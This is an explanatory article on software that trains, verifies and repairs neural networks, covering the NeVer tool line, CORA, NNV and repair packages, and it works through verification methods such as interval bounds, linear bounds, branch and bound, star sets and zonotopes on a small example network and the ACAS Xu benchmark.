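# Software tools that learn, verify and repair neural networks, and how they compare with other verifiers

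## What does it mean to verify and repair a neural network?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that it obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. If some input breaks the rule, a program can repair the network by changing it until it complies, while disturbing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. Both tasks are needed because a network is learned from examples, and nobody can read its weights like an ordinary program to see what it will do on an input that wasn't in the training data. This matters most where a network controls something dangerous, such as an aircraft or a car.

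Most tools in the field only verify neural networks. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) describes an earlier program, NeVer, as the first package to combine learning, verification and repair.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and passes every result through a simple nonlinear function. In this field the usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If h(i−1) is the output of one layer, the next layer computes

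h(i) = ReLU(W(i) · h(i−1) + b(i)),

and the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training chooses the weights W and the biases b. Afterwards they stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function, made of flat pieces that meet along creases where some ReLU switches between passing its input through and returning zero.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as an example from here on. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

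- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

At most one of the two neurons is ever positive, so y is simply the distance between x1 and x2.

A property is a rule of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write it as "for all x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds", where f is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. For the small network, property A is that y is at most 1 for all inputs in the square. It holds because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. Property B, that y is at most 0.8, fails at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where y equals 1.

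Much research concerns a property called local robustness. Interest in it began with the discovery that changing pixels by amounts too small to see can change an accurate image classifier's answer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. Suppose the small network labels a pair of inputs "far apart" when y exceeds 0.5 and "close" otherwise. At (0.9, 0.1), y is 0.8. Moving each input by at most δ changes y by at most 2δ, so the label stays the same for every δ below 0.15. At δ = 0.15, the inputs to check include (0.75, 0.25), where y is 0.5 and the label is "close".

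Local robustness is popular partly because nothing better is available. Nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures of a pedestrian, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the common approach is to take a small region around each picture in the training data and require the network to behave well there. A proof for one region doesn't show how the network behaves between regions. Global robustness covers all inputs at once, but proving it requires two copies of the network side by side, one for the original input and one for the altered input. Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks. Other properties come from engineers' knowledge of the network's intended job and have little to do with small perturbations.

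### Why testing cannot settle the question

Suppose an engineer tests property B on all 25 combinations of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The two inputs never differ by more than 0.8, so every test passes even though the property is false. Random sampling does better here. The violating inputs fill two corner triangles that make up 4% of the square, and 50 random points would miss both only about 13% of the time. But that figure depends on the size of the violating region, which the tester does not know. If the limit were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the region would shrink to one ten-thousandth of the square, and 1,000 random tests would miss it about 90% of the time.

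Real networks have far more than two inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, where one benchmark includes questions in which all 150,528 input values of an image may vary together. Testing every combination of just the lowest and highest settings of each value would take 2^150,528 runs.

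Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, searches for a violation by following the slope of the network's output, and often finds one quickly. If it finds none, one may still exist. The contest includes a set of problems called SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples that such attacks have difficulty finding, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof.

The argument for property A, by contrast, covers all the infinitely many points of the square at once, without checking any of them individually. A verifier has to produce such an argument automatically, for networks that no one can simplify by eye.

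### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or give up because its method is too weak or time has run out. It is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if it settles every question in its class, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always gave up would be sound. A more realistic example of a sound but incomplete method is a quick calculation that bounds h1 and h2 separately. Each is at most 1, so y is at most 2, which is true but too weak to confirm property A.

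Completeness is expensive, and Katz and colleagues proved why. For ReLU networks and properties made of linear inequalities, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which places it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one only has to run the network on it. Finding one, or showing that there is none, can be as hard as 3-SAT, the classic puzzle of choosing true or false for each of many variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. A single ReLU is enough to encode a clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

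1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is true and 0 if none is. A network built from such pieces can reach a certain output only if the whole puzzle has a solution.

A complete method can therefore take a very long time to reach an answer. The naive method considers each ReLU as both active and inactive, which gives four cases for the small network and 2^300 for a network with 300 ReLUs. Practical verifiers avoid most of these cases most of the time, but none is guaranteed to do so on every network.

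### ACAS Xu, the standard example

The oldest benchmark in the field is a set of networks with 300 ReLUs each, built for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft whether and how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Katz and colleagues report that its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory of certified aircraft hardware. The developers then explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

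Each network has six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder (ρ, in feet), the angle at which the intruder appears (θ, in radians), the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft (in feet per second). Its five outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the network recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

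Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. For a continuous function of five variables that is still a finite sample, and Katz and colleagues judged it insufficient to show that faulty advice does not exist. They wrote down ten properties instead. Property 3, in words, is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the input set is

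- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
- ψ ≥ 3.10
- own speed ≥ 980
- intruder speed ≥ 960

and the required output is

score(clear of conflict) > min(score(weak left), score(weak right), score(strong left), score(strong right)).

Headings run from −π to π, so a value of 3.10 or more means that the intruder is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The output condition is met if at least one turn beats "clear of conflict".

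Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, proved property 3 for all 42 networks on which they tried it, in a little under eight hours in total. It timed out on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. When a verifier finds a counterexample, a person still has to decide whether the network or the property is wrong. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table, and the researchers said that retraining would address it. Property 2, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers concluded that these networks were behaving acceptably, because they have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

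The same problems are now routine. In the contest's version, tools check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 in 2026, with the property holding in 139 cases and failing in 47.

### How a question reaches a verifier

To compare verifiers, every tool has to read the same network and the same property, which the field stores in separate files. The network goes into an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file. ONNX is an open standard that stores a model as a graph of common operations, so that a network trained in one program can run in another. The property goes into a VNN-LIB file. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, based this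 format on SMT-LIB, an existing language for logic solvers. The two files are deliberately kept separate. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which sets out a stricter second version of the format, point out that this lets a verifier work on the same file that will be used in practice rather than on a translation of it.

For the small network and property B, the assertions in a VNN-LIB file would read as follows, with X_0 and X_1 for the two inputs, Y_0 for the output, and the comparison sign in front:

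```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 0.8))
```

The last line states the opposite of property B because, in the contest, a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, and the verifier determines whether any input fits the description. The answer "sat", for satisfiable, means that some input fits, such as (1, 0) here, and the property fails. The answer "unsat" means that no input fits and the property holds. Changing 0.8 to 1.0 in the last line would make the file test property A, and a verifier should then return "unsat".

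The convention follows from the logic. "Every allowed input is safe" and "no allowed input is unsafe" are the same statement, and solvers that use SMT-LIB look for a single assignment of values that satisfies a list of constraints. A "sat" answer also comes with evidence that anyone can check by running the network.

Users have to negate their property by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues complain about, and a small mistake can change the result. If the last line used "at least 1.0" instead of "more than 1.0", the result for property A would be "sat", because y reaches exactly 1 at two corners. The negation of a robustness property has to list every other class as a possible winner, and it is satisfied if any one of them wins. Not all published examples negate the property. The cruise-control example in the paper by Demarchi and colleagues states the safe range of the output, an acceleration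 between −3 and 1, so under the contest's convention "sat" would mean only that the controller behaves safely for at least one input.

### Learning, verifying, repairing

Learning, verification and repair form a loop, which NeVer 2.0 illustrates. Learning takes an untrained network and a dataset and returns a trained network. It adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, which Guidotti and colleagues write as the average error over n labelled examples plus a penalty for overly complex models. Because the loss measures error only on those n examples, a low loss does not prove a property that covers infinitely many inputs.

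Verification checks whether a trained network satisfies a property. It returns yes or no, with a counterexample if it has one. Repair uses the counterexamples to change the network. NeVer 2.0 does this by retraining the network using the counterexamples that the verifier found.

The verifier then has to check the changed network again, because it is a new function and the old results no longer apply to it. Suppose the verifier returns (1, 0) as a counterexample to property B, and a repair lowers the weight on h1 from 1 to 0.8. The output at (1, 0) is now 0.8, as required, but at (0, 1) it is still 1. Lowering both weights to 0.8 makes property B true everywhere, but it also changes outputs that already satisfied the property. For example, the output at (0.5, 0) drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A more careful repair adds one neuron to subtract ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.8) from the output. This caps y at 0.8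 and changes the output only in the two corners where it was too high.

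## Which tools combine learning, verification and repair?

Few packages combine learning, verification and repair. NeVer did so from 2010, as did the 2020 prototype of its successor, NeVer 2.0. The same group now maintains pyNeVer, a Python library that trains and verifies networks but does not repair them. Other groups' packages mostly handle one or two of the three tasks.

### NeVer

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built NeVer for multilayer perceptrons, an older name for fully connected feed-forward networks, and used it on shallow ones. According to Guidotti and colleagues, NeVer used an existing machine-learning library, Shark, to train the network and an existing solver, HySAT, to check it. Any other solver that could combine Boolean reasoning with linear arithmetic could have replaced HySAT.

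In NeVer, a network was "safe" if its output always stayed within fixed bounds. Tacchella (2011) explains in *NeVer* that the tool checked this by searching for a solution to a Boolean combination of linear constraints, meaning inequalities such as 2x + y ≤ 3 joined by "and", "or" and "not". A smooth activation function does not fit that form, so NeVer gave the solver an abstract network, which allows every output of the real network and some others.

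Suppose a single neuron takes an input x between 0 and 0.8 and outputs the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The output rises from 0.5 to just under 0.69, so it never exceeds 0.7. A crude abstraction might record only that the output is between 0.5 and 0.74 when x is between 0 and 1. This allows an output of 0.72 at x = 0.3, so the solver would report a violation of the 0.7 limit there, although the real output is about 0.57. A finer abstraction sets separate limits for each stretch of length 0.2. On the last stretch, from 0.6 to 0.8, the output then lies between 0.64 and 0.69, and the solver finds no violation.

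NeVer automated this process. A blog post, decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), sets out the loop that Pulina and Tacchella used:

1. The solver checks the abstract network. If it finds no violation, the real network is safe too, and the loop ends.
2. If the solver finds a violation, NeVer runs the real network on the same input. If the real output is also out of bounds, the network is unsafe, and the loop ends.
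3. If the real output is within bounds, the counterexample is spurious. NeVer makes the abstraction finer and returns to the first step.

Pulina and Tacchella called the method counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement. "Triggered" replaces the usual word "guided" because NeVer used a spurious counterexample only as a sign that the abstraction was too coarse, not to choose which part to refine.

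Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to repair the network. They reasoned that such an input marks a weak spot in the abstract network, and that the real network might have a hidden weak spot nearby, so they added these inputs to the training data and retrained the network. According to decomposition.al, in their experiments the retrained network's outputs fell in an interval closer to the safe one.

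This is a looser sense of repair than correcting a proven fault, because the real network behaved properly on every spurious counterexample. Retraining moved its outputs further from the limits in places where the verifier could not yet rule out a violation. NeVer then had to verify the new network, as after any repair.

The main case study was an industrial robot arm with six rotating joints. The network predicted the position of the tool at the end of the arm from the six joint angles, and NeVer proved that the prediction stayed inside a safe region. But the network had only three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples in 0.64 seconds.

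These numbers matter for repair because the loop calls the training procedure repeatedly. According to a post on decomposition.al, repair would probably be impractical for a network that takes days to train, though verification would still be useful. The post also raises two objections to the choice of problem: geometry gives the arm's position from its joint angles without any learning, and a program can keep a number within bounds by cutting it off at the limit. The second objection is fair for this property, but cutting off the output would not help with a property that relates outputs to inputs, such as local robustness. Pulina and Tacchella considered a property of this kind in a follow-up paper. They called it "local safety", which roughly means that an input close to a training example should produce an output close to that example's. They also chose a harder function for the arm,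 predicting internal forces and torques from the positions and velocities of the joints.

### The NeVer 2.0 prototype

In 2020 Guidotti and colleagues rebuilt the package for deep networks, replacing both of NeVer's main components. PyTorch, a widely used learning framework, took over the training from Shark. For verification the prototype called three external programs, each with a different approach:

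- Marabou turns a question about a network into a set of constraints and looks for a solution.
- ERAN uses abstract interpretation, which calculates with sets that enclose the network's possible values.
- MIPVerify uses mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers.

A user could supply a property as an SMT-LIB file or choose a ready-made local robustness property for a particular data sample.

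NeVer 2.0 connected these programs through its own description of a network as a graph of layers. The description held just enough information for a converter to build a working PyTorch model, or for another component to write the problem in a verifier's language, but it could not compute an output itself. Supporting another framework therefore required only a new converter.

The prototype also added a fourth task, pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller and, the developers hoped, easier to verify. It offered two methods. Weight pruning sets every weight below a threshold to zero. Network slimming removes whole neurons, which it selects using the weights of the batch normalisation layers. (Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network to make training more stable.)

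The prototype could represent only networks made of fully connected, batch normalisation and ReLU layers, with each layer connected just to the next. It came with two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing items), and one training procedure, based on the Adam optimiser.

For repair, Guidotti and colleagues kept NeVer's method of retraining on counterexamples, which they called "a sort of adversarial training guided by verification". Repair was the only one of the four tasks without a dedicated interface in the code, with a defined input and output. It relied on the verifier to return a counterexample, the dataset component to accept an extra training sample, and the training procedure to run again.

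Changing verifiers also changed what the network could learn from. NeVer used spurious counterexamples produced by its own abstraction, whereas Marabou and MIPVerify look for inputs on which the real network fails. Retraining on those inputs is closer to repair in the strict sense. It is unknown how well this worked in NeVer 2.0, because Guidotti and colleagues reported experiments only on pruning and verification. They planned to link verification and learning more closely once they had their own verification algorithms.

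### pyNeVer and its own verifier

Those algorithms appeared in 2021, when Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella presented *pyNeVer*, a Python library with a built-in verifier based on star sets, which describe regions with flat faces. The verifier's distinctive feature is that the user can choose how precisely it treats each neuron. The complete analysis treats every neuron exactly. The over-approximate analysis encloses every undecided neuron in a simple shape, which is fast but may be too loose to prove a true property. A mixed analysis treats only some neurons exactly.

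The developers tested the three modes on nine problems from the ACAS Xu aircraft benchmark whose properties all hold. The complete analysis proved all nine in about 24 minutes in total. The mixed analysis, which treated at most one neuron per layer exactly, proved seven in about two and a half minutes. The over-approximate analysis proved none, because the developers had picked problems that it could not settle.

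On the same laptop and the same problems, Marabou's complete analysis took almost five hours, NNV's took about 13 minutes, and one version of ERAN's took just over three minutes. One of ERAN's approximate versions also proved eight of the nine. pyNeVer therefore performed respectably for a new tool in 2021, but it was not the fastest available.

Demarchi (2023) explains in a doctoral thesis, *Experimenting with Constraint Programming Techniques in Artificial Intelligence*, that pyNeVer contains the methods for training and verification, while two graphical programs, CoCoNet and NeVer2, make them accessible to people who do not want to write code. In CoCoNet, a user can assemble a network from blocks, attach properties to it, and save the result as an ONNX file and a property file. NeVer2, the current form of NeVer 2.0, adds windows for training and verification. In the version described in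 the thesis, the training window offers the two image datasets or the user's own data, and the verification window offers the complete, over-approximate and mixed analyses.

In *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi and Guidotti (2022) tried using a spurious counterexample to decide which neurons the verifier should treat exactly. The original NeVer lacked this "guided" refinement. In their experiments it performed no better than the existing method, and Demarchi left it out of the graphical program, NeVer2, as too experimental.

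The developers present version 1.3.2 in NeVerTools' *pyNeVer*, its page on the Python Package Index, as a tool for the design, training and verification of neural networks. "Design" means building a network layer by layer in Python. To verify a property, a user can run a single command:

```
python never2_launcher.py -t 60 model.onnx property.vnnlib ssbp
```

The option `-t` sets a time limit. The last word of the command selects either SSLP, which combines star sets with linear programming, or SSBP, which adds bound propagation and step-by-step refinement. A second script runs a list of problems from a table. The team used SSBP in VNN-COMP 2024. Neither pyNeVer nor NeVer2 is among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026.

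Version 1.3.2 of pyNeVer can verify fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across a whole image. An older description of pyNeVer also included the sigmoid, the S-shaped function from the example above, so verification now supports more types of layer but fewer functions.

According to NeVerTools' *Training* documentation, the library has a single training strategy, which uses PyTorch. The user chooses the loss, the optimiser, the number of passes through the data and the share of data to set aside for validation. The loss does not use the verifier's results. Users can also supply a function that alters the network just before each weight update, which the developers use to prepare networks for pruning.

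Anyone may use and modify pyNeVer, but its licence has an added condition, the Commons Clause, that forbids selling the package or services whose value comes substantially from it.

### What became of repair in the NeVer line

pyNeVer's public repository contains modules for abstraction, conversion, pruning, training and verification, but none for repair. It would be natural to conclude that the developers removed the feature. Their own accounts suggest instead that the repair method they had planned never reached the library.

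Guidotti (2021) wrote in *Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* that the complete version of NeVer 2.0 "will provide" repair along with training, verification and pruning. *Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, which Guidotti published the same year, listed repair among the tool's existing capabilities but listed a repair method based on valid counterexamples as future work. The two statements are compatible if the existing capability was the simple retraining of the 2020 prototype. NeVerTools described an early release of pyNeVer as a package for "training, pruning and verification". In *Verification and Repair of Machine Learning Models*, a thesis partly about repair, Guidotti (2022) credited the library only with training, verification and "management" of networks. The group's home page, Neural Verification, now calls NeVer 2.0 a beta version of a tool for learning and verification.

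pyNeVer does not automate the loop of verification and retraining, but it supplies the separate steps, so a user can still carry out the loop by hand. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the user can work out the correct output, add the counterexample and that output to the dataset, retrain the network and verify it again.

Guidotti gave two reasons to look for alternatives to such a loop. Verification takes so much computation that repeating it after every round of training works only for small networks, and retraining produces a different network, which may misbehave in new ways. He and his colleagues had already tried a more direct method on convolutional image classifiers. They treated the weights as unknowns in a mixed-integer program and added constraints requiring the network to withstand a given set of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

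The networks had too many weights for this to work, so the researchers kept the convolutional layers, replaced the later layers with a simpler model, and repaired only that model. The resulting hybrid resisted the adversarial examples they had created before the repair, including the ones in the constraints. It did not resist new examples from the same attack, so repairing specific inputs had not repaired the regions around them.

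### Packages from other groups

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, comes closest to pyNeVer in its range of tasks. Its developers say, in a description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, that it verifies networks both on their own and in a closed loop, where the network controls a system such as a car and has to keep it safe over a period of time. CORA can also train robust networks. During training it sends whole sets of inputs through the network, where ordinary training sends only individual examples. These sets are zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat faces.

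NNV is a MATLAB verifier from Vanderbilt University. The latest version, NNV 3, handles an unusually wide range of problems, including networks that process graphs or video, changes to a network's weights, and fairness. When a property fails, NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it. A repair method could use this set, but the NNV team's description mentions neither repair nor training. The same is true of n2v, the team's new Python successor to NNV. The team wrote n2v to work directly with PyTorch and without the MATLAB licence that NNV and CORA require.

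Two other packages focus on repair. SpecRepair takes a trained network, retrains it on counterexamples and uses a verifier to check the result. AIREPAIR runs existing repair methods on the same network so that users can compare them.

The table shows which tasks each package performs. A dash means the developers do not present the task as one of the package's functions.

| Package | Learning | Verification | Repair |
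|---|---|---|---|
| NeVer (2010–2011) | Yes, with Shark | Yes, with HySAT and abstraction refinement | Yes, by retraining on spurious counterexamples |
| NeVer 2.0 prototype (2020) | Yes, with PyTorch | Yes, through Marabou, ERAN and MIPVerify | Yes, by retraining on counterexamples |
| pyNeVer 1.3.2 | Yes, with PyTorch | Yes, with SSLP or SSBP | – |
| CORA | Yes, using sets of inputs | Yes, including closed loops | – |
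| NNV 3 | – | Yes, including closed loops | – |
| n2v | – | Yes | – |
| SpecRepair | – | Yes, as part of repair | Yes, by retraining on counterexamples |
| AIREPAIR | – | – | Yes, by running existing methods |

Tools with a "yes" under both learning and verification can connect the two in very different ways. In pyNeVer, the two tasks share a library and a network format, but training does not specially prepare a network for verification unless the user prunes it. CORA uses the same kind of calculation for both, so training accounts for how the network behaves on whole sets of inputs. SpecRepair has no separate function for training a network from scratch, but its repair links training to verification more closely than pyNeVer does, because it uses counterexamples to guide further training.

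## How do these tools check a network?

A verifier calculates with whole sets of values because it cannot run a network on infinitely many inputs. It starts with a set that contains every allowed input, calculates a set that contains everything the first layer can produce from those inputs, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. Calculating the exact reachable set takes too long, so the final set usually includes some values the network never produces. As with NeVer's abstract network, a proof for this larger set is valid, but a violation may be spurious.

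The tools differ mainly in the shapes they use to represent these sets and in how they split a problem they cannot settle in one pass.

### Interval bounds

The simplest shape is a box, which records a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. For z = w·x + b this gives

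upper(z) = Σ max(w, 0)·u + Σ min(w, 0)·l + b

and swapping u and l gives the lower limit. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the small network, let z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1 be the values that enter the two ReLUs. Both lie between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits gives the earlier bound, y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove property A.

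The limits on h1 and h2 are exact, since each neuron does reach 1. But the two neurons never reach 1 on the same input, and a box does not record how its values depend on each other. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a minimal example: if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2.

Interval bounds are still useful because computing them takes little more computation than running the network twice. They also show which ReLUs are stable, meaning that the verifier can treat them as linear functions. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is stable because it passes its input through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it is stable because it always returns zero. The verifier has to approximate or split only when a ReLU is unstable, with l below 0 and u above 0. Both ReLUs in the small network are unstable.

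### Linear bounds

To keep track of how values depend on each other, a verifier can bound each neuron by a formula instead of a number. Between l and u, the graph of an unstable ReLU lies below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2, which gives

- h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
- h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

The inputs cancel when the two lines are added, leaving y ≤ 1. This proves property A without any case distinction.

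Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU from below. CROWN, or equivalently DeepPoly, uses both upper and lower lines to carry bounds through a deep network. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe it as a backward substitution. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. Then it substitutes the formula for the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The bound is the largest value of the resulting expression over the input box.

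Each line depends on its neuron's limits l and u, and narrower limits bring the line closer to the ReLU. LeCates and Wu's program, Luna, therefore starts with interval bounds, then runs an extra backward pass for each layer with unstable neurons before the final pass from the output.

Linear bounds can fail to prove a true property, although property A doesn't show this. Suppose the network returned h1 and h2 as two separate outputs, and property C required that they never both exceed 0.4. Property C is true because one of them is always zero. But when x1 equals x2, the two upper lines allow h1 = h2 = 0.5, so linear bounds cannot prove it.

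### Splitting a problem into smaller ones

A verifier can resolve this by splitting the inputs into two cases, based on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 is at least x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y is at most 1. If x1 is smaller, then h1 = 0 and h2 = x2 − x1, so y is again at most 1. Interval arithmetic is now enough to prove property A. Property C also follows, because one of the neurons is zero in each case.

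Branch and bound automates such splits. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard version, which keeps a queue of unsolved problems that at first contains only the original question:

1. Take a problem from the queue and calculate its margin, which is how far the enclosing set of outputs stays from breaking the property.
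2. If the margin is positive, this problem is solved.
3. If the margin is negative, choose an unstable ReLU and put two new problems into the queue, one in which its input is at least 0 and one in which it is below 0.
4. If the queue is empty, the property holds.

If a problem still has a negative margin after every ReLU has a fixed sign, the procedure reports that the property fails. Most tools also run an attack first to look for counterexamples, since finding one ends the search.

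Splitting a problem usually improves the margin. Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on five image networks. They found that the margin stayed the same or grew in at least 96.6% of the steps from a problem to one of its parts. They used this pattern to fix several ReLUs at once and skip to the depth where a proof was likely to succeed, which reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

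A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x1 in half lowers the interval bound on y from 2 to 1.5. Cutting x2 in half too gives four smaller squares, each with a bound of 1, which proves property A. A cut along the diagonal x1 = x2 proves it with only two pieces, because it fixes the sign of each ReLU's input. Hjort and Rezine (2026) generalise the diagonal cut in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*. Their method can divide the input set along any flat surface, and it chooses the cut so that more neurons become linear.

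### Star sets in pyNeVer and NNV

A star set consists of a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are basis vectors, and a list of linear constraints on the coefficients of those vectors. It contains the points

c + V·α, for all α that satisfy C·α ≤ d.

The input square is a star with centre (0, 0), the two coordinate directions as basis vectors, and the constraints 0 ≤ α1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ α2 ≤ 1. A linear layer with weights W and biases b changes the centre c to W·c + b and the basis V to W·V, and leaves the constraints unchanged, with no loss of precision. After the first layer of the small network, the star contains the points (α1 − α2, α2 − α1) under the same constraints.

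SSLP, the older of pyNeVer's two algorithms, then processes the ReLUs one at a time. For each neuron, it first finds the limits by solving two linear programs, which minimise and maximise c_j + V_j·α subject to C·α ≤ d, where j is the neuron's row (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024, *NeVer2*). For the first neuron the limits are −1 and 1, so the ReLU is unstable, and there are two ways to handle it.

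The exact method splits the star in two. One part gains the constraint α1 − α2 ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. The other gains α1 − α2 < 0, and its first coordinate becomes zero. When SSLP reaches the second neuron, the linear programs show that its sign is already fixed in both parts, so neither part is split again. This leaves two stars instead of the four cases of the naive method. Neither contains a point with y above 1, which proves property A, and neither contains a point with both neurons above 0.4, which proves property C.

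The approximate way keeps a single star and adds a new variable, here α3, for the output of the ReLU. Three constraints tie it to the input z:

- α3 ≥ 0
- α3 ≥ z
- α3 ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of output against input, these constraints enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. Applying them to both neurons fills in the space between the two exact stars. The exact outputs (h1, h2) lie on two edges of a triangle, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), while the approximate star contains the whole triangle. The largest y over this star is still 1, which is enough to prove property A. But the star also contains (0.5, 0.5), so it cannot be used to prove property C.

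Exact treatment can double the number of stars at every unstable neuron. Approximate treatment keeps the number of stars constant, but every unstable neuron adds a variable to all later linear programs. pyNeVer's mixed analysis ranks the neurons in a layer by the area of their triangles (−l·u/2) and splits only on the neuron with the largest area. In an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers, this produces at most 2^6 = 64 stars.

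SSBP, the newer algorithm, propagates linear bounds instead of solving most of these linear programs, and it splits only where a proof needs it. According to the developers' account in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), it first uses the bounds to separate stable neurons from unstable ones and propagates an approximate star. If this star does not touch the unsafe outputs, the branch is finished. Otherwise, SSBP checks for a real counterexample, and if there is none, it splits on an unstable ReLU and repeats the process on both parts.

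For property C, the approximate star touches the unsafe region at points such as (0.45, 0.45). No input produces such an output, so SSBP would split on one of the neurons, and both parts would then be safe. The rule for choosing the neuron is a setting, and NeVerTools' *Verification* documentation lists several options, such as taking neurons in network order. The default is to choose the neuron whose split most changes the limits on the inputs.

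NNV also uses star sets, but increases the precision of the whole analysis in stages. According to its developers in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it first runs the network on a fixed number of samples to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a loose approximation, then a tighter one that uses zonotopes to filter the neurons beforehand, and finally the exact analysis if the network is small enough. The developers sometimes start at a later stage, depending on the benchmark. Working in stages saves time when the loose approximation can settle a question, but a hard question has to go through every stage.

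NNV can also return every counterexample instead of just one in the exact stage, because exact splitting never adds variables and the constraints on each final star are still constraints on the original inputs. For property B, which requires y ≤ 0.8, adding y > 0.8 to the two final stars leaves x1 − x2 > 0.8 in one and x2 − x1 > 0.8 in the other. These are the two corner triangles where the property fails.

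Star sets can also describe changes to a network's weights (*NNV3*, 2026). If the input is a single point and only one layer's weights change, that layer's reachable set is exact, because the layer's output is then a linear function of the weights. If the weights of several layers change, they multiply each other, so NNV has to approximate.

### Zonotopes in PyRAT and CORA

A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared "noise symbols" ε1, ε2 and so on, which vary independently between −1 and 1:

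x = β + a1·ε1 + a2·ε2 + … + am·εm.

The limits of x are β − Σ|a| and β + Σ|a|, so a verifier can read them off without solving a linear program. Linear layers are exact here too. For an unstable ReLU, PyRAT uses a band between two parallel lines. With a = u/(u − l) and b = −u·l/(u − l), the ReLU always lies between a·z and a·z + b, so Lemesle and colleagues write its output as

h = a·z + b/2 + (b/2)·ε_new,

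where the new noise symbol moves h from one edge of the band to the other.

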